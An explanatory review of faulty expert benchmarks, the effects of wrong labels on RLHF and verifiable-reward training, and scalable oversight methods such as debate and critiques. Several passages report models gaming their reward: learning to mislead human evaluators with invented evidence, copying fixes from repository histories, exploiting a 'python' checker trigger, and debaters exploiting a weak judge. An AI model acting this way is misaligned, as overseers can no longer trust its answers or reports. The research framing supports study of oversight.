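For the other two benchmarks, the physicists checked questions including ones the model had answered correctly. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids, all written by expert researchers. Each question went to one specialist, who had to outline an approach before reading the reference solution. The specialists found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. After these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

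This is better evidence than the HLE-Physics result, because nearly all the questions stayed in the test and the grader was the same before and after. The repairs still depended on one specialist's judgement for each question, and the specialists could use AI tools if they verified the results themselves.

CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-level physics challenges, was harder to audit because its official answers are secret. The auditors had to solve each challenge themselves. Even with a large university physics department and some outside help, they had the people and expertise to cover only 56, which left a fifth of the benchmark unchecked. They found 21 of the 56 faulty, repaired 19 and dropped two.

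GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on the remaining 54 challenges. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had reported a score of 32.3% on all 70. The faulty questions explain little of this difference, because the model scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges with the original wording and the auditors' own answers. Even if it had failed all 14 unaudited challenges, it would have scored 66% overall. Most of the gap must therefore come from how the two groups ran or graded the test, or from differences between the official answers and the auditors' answers. Ansari and colleagues suspect grading errors, but they could not check this without the official answers or the grades for individual questions.

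They also cite an audit by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions. After the corrections, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4%. The two audits used different models and different corrections, so their similar scores only loosely support each other.

### Mathematics and code

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Checking a problem is slow, since a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours and the hardest take days. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, began an AI-assisted review in 2026. In May, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow.

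Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the benchmark's 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems, removed 12, and released the remaining 338 on 12 June 2026. It changed or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group (38%), and 128 of the 300 in the easier tiers (43%). Models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to a short news item from Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

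Coding benchmarks use automated tests instead of a reference answer. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature in a real software project, and its code counts as correct if it passes the tests. The tests can reject good code if they require details that the description doesn't mention, such as a particular function name.

SWE-bench Verified was itself the product of a second check, released by OpenAI in August 2024 to fix problems in an earlier benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its auditors had examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which Blockchain News describes as those that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of those 138 tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.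 The Decoder mistakenly reported the 59.4% as a share of all 500 tasks. The audit does not show whether the other 362 tasks are sound.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The audit covered the 731 public tasks and used models' attempts and records of how they failed to find suspect ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that tasks from real software projects were too strict, too vague or misleading as tests of a model.

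### What an audit of failures misses

An auditor with little time will naturally start with the questions that good models fail, since a wrong reference answer usually shows up as a failure. But this method misses any wrong reference answer that the models matched, so the number of faults it finds is a minimum for the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions that experts checked | Faulty share of the whole benchmark |
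|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed them | At least 16% |
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202, chosen because GPT-5.6-Sol failed them | At least 43% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, as far as expertise allowed | At least 30% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 60% |

An audit that checks only the questions a model got wrong could miss many faulty ones, as CMT-Benchmark shows. Only 20 of its 50 original questions were sound, yet GPT-5.6-Sol was marked correct on about 30 before the repairs. Even if it answered all 20 sound questions correctly, it must also have received credit on about ten of the 30 faulty ones, which such an audit would have overlooked. In some cases, the model may have harmlessly reached the expected answer by guessing an assumption that the question's author had left out.

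SWE-bench Pro is a more worrying example. The top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed all the others. It may have guessed well on some vague tasks, or it may have seen the solutions. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' stored histories.

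Auditing only the questions that one model fails can also favour that model. If GPT-5.6-Sol fails a faulty question, the auditors remove it, but if only a competitor fails it, the question stays in the test and lowers that competitor's score. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol gained 31 points from the audit, Anthropic's Fable 5 gained 29 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24. On CMT-Benchmark, where the specialists checked every question, GPT-5.6-Sol gained the least of the three. These results fit the expected bias, but two benchmarks are too few to prove it, and the models did not all have the same tools. Auditors can reduce the problem by also checking a random sample of the questions that the model passed.

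Auditors can have a stake in what they find. A company whose models fail a test gains if the test turns out to be faulty, and a benchmark's organisers gain if it turns out to be sound. This may help explain why HLE's organisers report lower fault rates than outsiders do, although the outsiders also used broader definitions of a fault. The Decoder suggests another motive for OpenAI, since a benchmark whose solutions have leaked into training data can make rival models look better. But OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and endorsed SWE-bench Pro, and Epoch found the errors in its own benchmark, so their admissions are more credible because they were embarrassing. The best protection against bias is to publish the corrected questions with reasons, so that a specialist with no stake in the result can check them.

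### Why expert authors still need a checker

Experts wrote many of the faulty questions, and the benchmarks made up of their original questions had higher error rates than those with public sources. Using the same method, the Yale auditors found benchmark errors in 43% of HLE-Physics questions, compared with 13% to 26% of questions in the three public-source benchmarks. HLE's difficulty filter probably explains some of this difference. Another likely reason is that generations of students have worked through many textbook exercises and their complaints have led to corrections, whereas an original research question may have been solved only by its author.

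Authors also have trouble noticing what they have left out. One CritPt challenge asks for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two common conventions its numbers follow, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A physicist who always uses one convention would not notice the omission. This makes it hard to choose a checker, because a close colleague may make the same unstated assumption and reach the same answer, while someone from outside the subfield may be unable to solve the problem.

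The checker should therefore solve the question before seeing the reference answer and write down every assumption. If the two answers differ, the author and checker can compare their assumptions, and if they still disagree, a third expert can decide. If the answers match, the checker's list may still reveal a convention that the question needs to state. This takes hours per question instead of five minutes, so it makes sense to do it after choosing the final set. For the 14 unaudited CritPt challenges and many of HLE's 689 undecided questions, the harder part will be finding someone who can do it.

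## How do wrong labels affect a model trained on them?

A wrong reference answer in a benchmark makes a model's score misleading without changing the model, but a model trained on wrong labels can learn the errors. The damage depends partly on how many labels are wrong, and even more on whether they consistently favor the same kind of wrong answer.

### From a label to a habit

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the man who takes apixaban. Reply A confidently tells him to take diclofenac with food for a few days. Reply B warns that taking the two drugs together makes bleeding more likely and refers him to a pharmacist. The rater doesn't know about the interaction, finds A clearer and more helpful, and records "A is better than B".

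A reward model turns many such comparisons into scores. The usual way to link the two is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, then:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A reward model scores replies A and B, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If 70% of raters prefer A, the best fit gives A a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The calculation is the same whether raters based their preference on pharmacology or on tone. The reward model also scores replies that no rater has seen, so if confident replies about some drugs won most comparisons, it will probably favour confident replies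 about other drugs too.

The developer then adjusts the chatbot to score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(lead/β). A chatbot that originally gave A and B equally often would give A 84% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. Three in ten raters preferred the safer reply, but the trained chatbot may almost never give it. Methods that skip the reward model and train directly on preferences optimise the same trade-off, so they amplify a majority's mistake in the same way.

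### Random errors slow learning

Some wrong labels are slips, such as clicking the wrong button, and are equally likely on any pair of replies. We can measure their effect by counting a label as +1 if it favours the better reply and −1 if it favours the worse one. If the labels would average m without slips, and slips flip a share e of them, the average becomes (1 − e)m − em, or (1 − 2e)m.

As long as the error rate e is below one half, the labels still favor the better reply on average, and the model can still learn the right preference, though from a weaker signal. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal half as strong needs four times as many labels to be equally clear. In general, a team needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would if none were wrong.

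| Share of labels flipped | Remaining signal | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler tested the effect of wrong labels on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. A model with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of outputs, and a larger model's scores determined which output in each pair counted as better. The researchers corrupted a chosen share of these preferences, trained the small model on the resulting data, and counted how often its new outputs beat its old ones.

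When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a 45% error rate, but at 50% it made the model slightly worse. The models are far smaller than current ones, but the pattern fits the arithmetic, in which the number of labels needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong. If all those errors were random, a project would need between 2.6 and 15 times as many labels as one without errors.

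### Shared errors teach the wrong preference

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of labeling error and found that the effect on the model depended on the error rate, not the kind of error. The first kind flipped labels at random, the second made mistakes more likely when two outputs were close in quality, and the third added random noise to the scores behind the labels. But in all three, the better output was still more likely than not to win a comparison. This isn't true of a systematic error, such as a false belief about drug interactions that most raters hold.

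Suppose that raters choose the better reply on 95% of ordinary prompts but on only 30% of specialist prompts, which make up a tenth of the total. Their overall accuracy is still high, at 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or 88.5%. If the 11.5% of wrong labels were spread at random, collecting about 1.7 times as many labels would make up for them. On the specialist prompts, however, if a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average label is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, so training pushes the model towards the worse reply.

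When most labels share an error, adding more data labeled the same way makes the model more certain to learn the wrong preference, just as adding voters who mostly share a mistake makes the wrong result more certain. The trained model then repeats the error to everyone who asks.

The usual check on a reward model won't reveal the problem either. Developers set aside some of the labels and see how many the finished model predicts. A reward model that always preferred the better reply would match 88.5% of them. One that had learned the raters' mistake would match 95% of the labels on ordinary prompts and 70% on specialist ones, or 92.5% overall. A team that used this check to choose between the two models would pick the wrong one.

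A model might avoid learning an error from specialist labels if it applied a lesson from ordinary prompts, such as that leaving out a warning is a fault. But a capable model can easily tell questions about blood thinners from questions about cooking, and every wrong specialist label is evidence that the lesson doesn't apply to specialist questions.

### When raters reward confidence

Systematic labelling errors can also depend on an output's style rather than its subject. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several chatbots complete the same kinds of task under different hidden instructions, including one to sound cautious and uncertain and another to sound authoritative and persuasive. The researchers told crowd workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia and mark which outputs contained factual errors. They also checked a smaller sample carefully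 themselves. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages fit samples of only 48 to 59 outputs per row, so their ranking of the three tones is uncertain. They also acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for small samples to explain. In the same study, raters' overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, which suggests that a chatbot trained on such scores could get higher ones by sounding more confident.

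In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models and measured the effect on human evaluators. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on general preferences about chatbot responses. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests that imitated how their evaluators checked code.

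They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after training, but correctness barely improved. The table shows how often the evaluators approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
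| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' wrong answers were more consistent and cited invented evidence that looked more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled people much less often, so the flawed reward probably made the other models more misleading.

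In the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, so a majority vote that could have reduced errors before training would tend to increase them afterwards. A team that measures its raters' accuracy once, before training, would miss this change.

The models were small, at about seven billion parameters. The passages were about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) long, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the study can't show whether specialists with enough time would also have been misled.

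### Wrong reference answers

Since 2025, many experiments on wrong labels have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models to reason. The model attempts each question several times, and a program (the checker) gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The training depends on whoever wrote the reference answers, even though no rater judges the attempts. Audits have found many wrong reference answers, even in expert-written benchmarks.

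In a popular version of the method, each attempt's reward counts relative to the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the reference answer is wrong, two of eight attempts match it, and the other six are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two wrong attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the six correct ones get −0.58. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. If no attempt matches the reference, all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

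Some experiments found little harm from errors in the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of the accuracy the same model reached when trained on correct answers.

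In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked those supposedly wrong answers. In a random sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original dataset listed only one, and in other cases the checking software failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format. They used AI models and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the dataset, then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems.

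The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The model had generated the wrong answers itself, so it could reproduce them easily, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the wrong answers were working better.

### Why some experiments find little harm

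Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with a model's own most frequent wrong ones. On mathematics and science questions, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Those gains are measured against the model before training, whereas Zhu and Kang's headline figures compare training on wrong answers with training on right ones. A model can improve on its starting point and still perform much worse than it would have with correct labels.

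The Qwen results are also a poor guide to how much labels matter, because some of these models improve even when the rewards carry almost no information. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training on entirely wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its final answer in the required format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes such gains to memory, since Qwen2.5 had probably seen the test problems already and training helped it recall them. If so, the model was learning little from the labels, and making them wrong could do little damage. Wrong labels hurt other models more. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Llama got worse once half the answers were wrong, and on mathematics it learned wrong answers nearly as fast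 as right ones.

The form of the error matters too. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the final result. In one set of experiments, random reversals lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The worst failures came from errors that a model could trigger on any question. For example, Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any answer to an arithmetic problem that contained the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a sound checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

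Some systematic errors did almost no harm. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with programming tests that passed some incorrect programs. This inflated the reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The model apparently had not learned to produce such programs at will.

This distinction helps to compare human raters' mistakes. A preference for confident wording is like the "python" trigger, because a chatbot can sound confident on any subject. A wrong reference answer to a single physics question has far less effect, since it matters only when the model is asked that question or a similar one. A false belief about apixaban falls between the two, because it affects every question about a common drug combination but not cooking advice.

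A model can also produce its own systematic errors. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested training that used the majority answer among a model's own attempts as the reference, with no outside labels. Performance improved at first and then fell sharply. The majority answers had been getting less accurate, and each round of training on them made the next round's answers worse. When the researchers excluded the wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable. This suggests that knowing which labels to leave out can help a team even without an expert to supply the right answers. But the researchers could identify the wrong answers only because they had the true ones.

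### What expert labels add

The experiments above mostly used artificial errors. Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of human errors in a dataset called BIRD. Each item in BIRD pairs a question in plain English with the database query that answers it. One researcher corrected a random sample of 600 training items, and another checked each correction. They found errors in 372 of the 600 (62%). Five AI models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected items than on the originals.

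This experiment is the most direct evidence that expert checking of training data improves the trained model. Its models are much larger than those in most of these experiments, and the researchers tested them on items whose errors another team had already corrected. However, the training set was small, and the results might differ with many thousands of items.

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, May 2026) compared four sources of labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews: crowd workers, students, an AI model (Gemma 3 27B) and one expert, a doctoral student who had worked on such labels before. In the crowd and student groups, three people labelled each sentence and the majority decided. The easier task was to choose a category, such as food or service, and say whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. The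 harder task also required marking the exact words that named the thing being reviewed.

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 sentences that two experts had labelled. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B, the best model they fine-tuned. The score penalises both missed and invented labels.

| Source of the training labels | Easier task | Harder task |
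|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| AI model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

With all four methods tested on each task, the expert's labels gave better results than the crowd's, by 0.1 to 1.3 points on the easier task and 4.8 to 12.7 points on the harder one. The main exception on the harder task was Gemma, which did best when its prompt contained examples it had labelled itself. Two students had misread the guidelines and marked categories as neutral when the sentence never mentioned them. The students' labels still worked well on the easier task, probably because the other raters outvoted these two on most sentences.

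The results suggest that a team should spend its expert time on the harder judgements. But the study had only one expert, who revised existing labels rather than labelling from scratch, and understanding restaurant reviews doesn't require a professional qualification. The expert may also have done well partly by following the same conventions as the people who labelled the test data, such as where a phrase ends.

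### Which errors can a team fix without an expert?

More labels and larger groups of raters reduce random errors, and neither requires an expert. A team can also discard comparisons between outputs of nearly equal quality. Gao and colleagues found that this helped when close calls had caused the errors, even though it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with purely random label flips, which are just as common among clear-cut pairs. They measured quality with the same model that defined the correct labels, an advantage a real project wouldn't have. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model generally didn't help.

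If the team knows how often errors occur, it can adjust the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this with a checker that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones, in both cases at random. One of its methods replaces each reward as follows:

corrected reward = (reward − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2)

The correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. The checker accepts a right answer 80% of the time, so right answers receive an average reward of 1 (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14), while wrong answers average 0. In the experiments, models trained with this correction performed almost as well as those trained with a perfect checker.

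The correction depends on every right answer having the same chance of rejection and every wrong one the same chance of acceptance. A team that knew only the raters' overall error rate of 11.5% would divide every signal by 1 − 2 × 0.115, or 0.77. On specialist prompts, where the raters are right 30% of the time, the signal would go from −0.4 to −0.52, so the correction would strengthen the wrong preference. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on data in which half of the reference answers were wrong, and it gave no consistent improvement even when they supplied the true error rate. Four other changes to the training algorithm did no better, and every version stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct answers.

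More elaborate methods estimate, for each pair of labels, how often raters give one when the other is correct, such as calling a harmful reply safe. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that these methods don't suit open-ended answers. A wrong reference answer to a mathematics problem could be any number, so a team has no fixed list of mistakes whose rates it could estimate.

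Somebody who can recognise systematic errors therefore has to check the labels, but they don't have to relabel everything. If a pharmacist checked 100 labels on specialist prompts and found 30 right, the true share of correct labels would probably be between 21% and 39%. That is precise enough to show that the labels do more harm than good. The team could then leave them out of training or pay the pharmacist to replace the most important ones.

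A team that doesn't know where its raters are weak could have someone check a random sample of 100 labels from the whole project. A checker with the right knowledge would find 11 or 12 errors on average. About seven of them would be among the ten or so labels on specialist prompts, a cluster worth investigating. A checker who shared the raters' false belief would approve those seven and probably mark the three correct specialist labels as mistakes.

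## Can non-experts judge expert-level work if they are given help?

A project that has no pharmacist to check its labels on blood thinners could instead help ordinary raters judge them. A search engine gave little help to the non-experts who attempted GPQA's science questions, but an AI model can also point out possible mistakes or argue the opposite case. Research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, tests whether people with such help can judge work they couldn't check alone.

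### Keeping experts out until the end

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable at a task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts, who can judge its answers reliably. The non-experts use whatever technique the researchers are testing to try to get dependable answers from the model, without the experts' help. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. For example, people without medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature, and doctors would then grade the advice.

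Researchers want a technique that works without experts, but they still need experts to test it because the non-experts can't tell whether they have succeeded. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of such a test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Four people answered 100 specialised exam questions with a chatbot's help, and the researchers combined their answers by a vote weighted by confidence. The combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, which implies about one mistake, but about 16 of those answers were wrong.

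The exam questions came from a benchmark called MMLU. A second group of four answered questions about 5,000-word stories from another benchmark, QuALITY, with a five-minute limit that kept them from reading the whole story. Each question in both tests has four options, so guessing would get 25% right.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
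| Non-experts with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The chatbot's help closed a little over half of the gap between non-experts and experts on the exams and a little under two-thirds on the stories. Participants lacked only time on the stories, so they could check an answer by asking the chatbot for a quotation and searching for it in the text. On the exams, they didn't have the knowledge to check answers directly. Some asked about each option in a fresh conversation to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. Participants learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic.

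Bowman and colleagues used the tests' existing answers in place of experts, so the people who wrote those answers had already done the experts' job. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which is impossible when nobody knows it. They excluded one person from each original group of five for doing far better alone than the others. The chatbot is long out of date, but researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software. Its users can't fully specify or check the program they want, and an expert who takes no part in producing the program evaluates it.

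### Written critiques

Critiques can help because confirming an error is often easier than finding it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot's code that should open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques, pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer who missed this can confirm it in seconds, since "/safedir2" begins the same way.

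The study's reviewers were contractors who also rated ChatGPT's outputs. They reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. To create known errors, contractors planted subtle bugs in code ChatGPT had written and described each one. The contractor who planted a bug could then act as the expert on it, even without the skill to find it.

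CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone. On code with the chatbot's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone.

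McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to shorter reviews, and less to missing knowledge, such as of a particular code library. This suggests that CriticGPT helped mostly by being thorough, which makes the result weaker evidence that critiques can make up for a lack of knowledge.

Researchers also tried a version of CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about code, that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters without critiques. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that the critic had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all answers, the problems it found would affect 6% of the total, the same as the rate without critiques. The second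 raters also decided what counted as a problem, and a persuasive critique could have misled them.

If a critique says that taking apixaban with diclofenac raises the risk of bleeding, a rater who knows no pharmacology has a specific claim to look up. But if the critic invents an interaction and the rater can't find it in a database, the rater may not know whether to believe the critic or the database.

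### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge with less expertise chooses between them. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that is true, training models to win debates should also train them to be truthful.

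Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) first tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team. Each question had two possible answers and was about a science fiction story that only the debaters could read. The judge saw their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. In a comparison set-up called consultancy, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

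Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04). Because some questions were arguable, the researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. Dishonest advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

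When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round and was bad at defending false answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used stronger AI debaters on questions about a text the judges couldn't see. These debates did help weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further.

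In a consultancy, where the judge has only one adviser, a more skilled adviser makes the judge less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges became less accurate with stronger AI advisers because they agreed with them more often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who questions one chatbot and then decides whether to accept its answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

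### Missing text and missing knowledge

A judge who lacks only a text can check quotations from it, and both debaters accept the text as the authority, but a judge who lacks knowledge has no comparable source to check. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) compared these situations using AI judges instead of people. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer. Judges who couldn't see the text also did better with debate than when they answered alone, but the results of that comparison were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic.

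*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of human judges who lack relevant knowledge. The researchers asked people about ten scientific and technical subjects, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject.

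Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). After a conversation with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate evidently corrected some false beliefs, but the judges were still far from reliable. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which would mean 53 right answers out of 92 after the debate, not clearly better than guessing. The final nine-point gap between the groups, which is approximate, could also be chance.

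Combining several judges' verdicts by a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people, and it lowered the accuracy of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also tested people with strong prior beliefs, here about COVID-19. They reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy, but debate was most helpful to people who already held the mainstream view. That is a drawback for annotation, because the raters who most need help are those who are confidently wrong.

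If the judge had trusted reference works, debaters could quote them to supply knowledge the judge lacks, much as they would quote a text the judge hasn't read. This helps only if the references agree. Micromedex and Lexicomp disagree about apixaban and diclofenac, so each debater could truthfully quote one of them, and the judge would need a pharmacist's expertise to decide which database to trust.

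Even judges with the 84% accuracy seen in Michael and colleagues' debates couldn't replace an expert, but they might save experts time. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and judges who hear a debate are right 84% of the time whether the model is right or wrong. They would reject about four of the five wrong answers and about 15 of the right ones. Following their verdicts would therefore produce about 16 mistakes, compared with five from accepting every answer. But an expert could find most of the model's errors by reviewing only the 19 or so rejected answers, about a fifth of the total.

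Debate may also be useful in training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study, also led by Kenton, as the first evidence that models trained with debate are less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than models given standard training on AI feedback. They cite another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

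### Splitting the task into checkable parts

Another approach is to break a hard judgement into questions that a non-expert can answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal to combine answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. For the reply about diclofenac, the subquestions might be which drugs the man takes, whether a named database lists an interaction between them, and whether the reply mentions it. A careful person without medical training can answer all three.

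Checking a reply through subquestions works only if somebody thinks of the right ones. A list that covers only dose and side effects would let the reply pass. An expert can write one list for all questions about drugs, so a few hours of that expert's time can support thousands of labels. A model could write the list instead, but the check would then have the same gaps as the model's knowledge.

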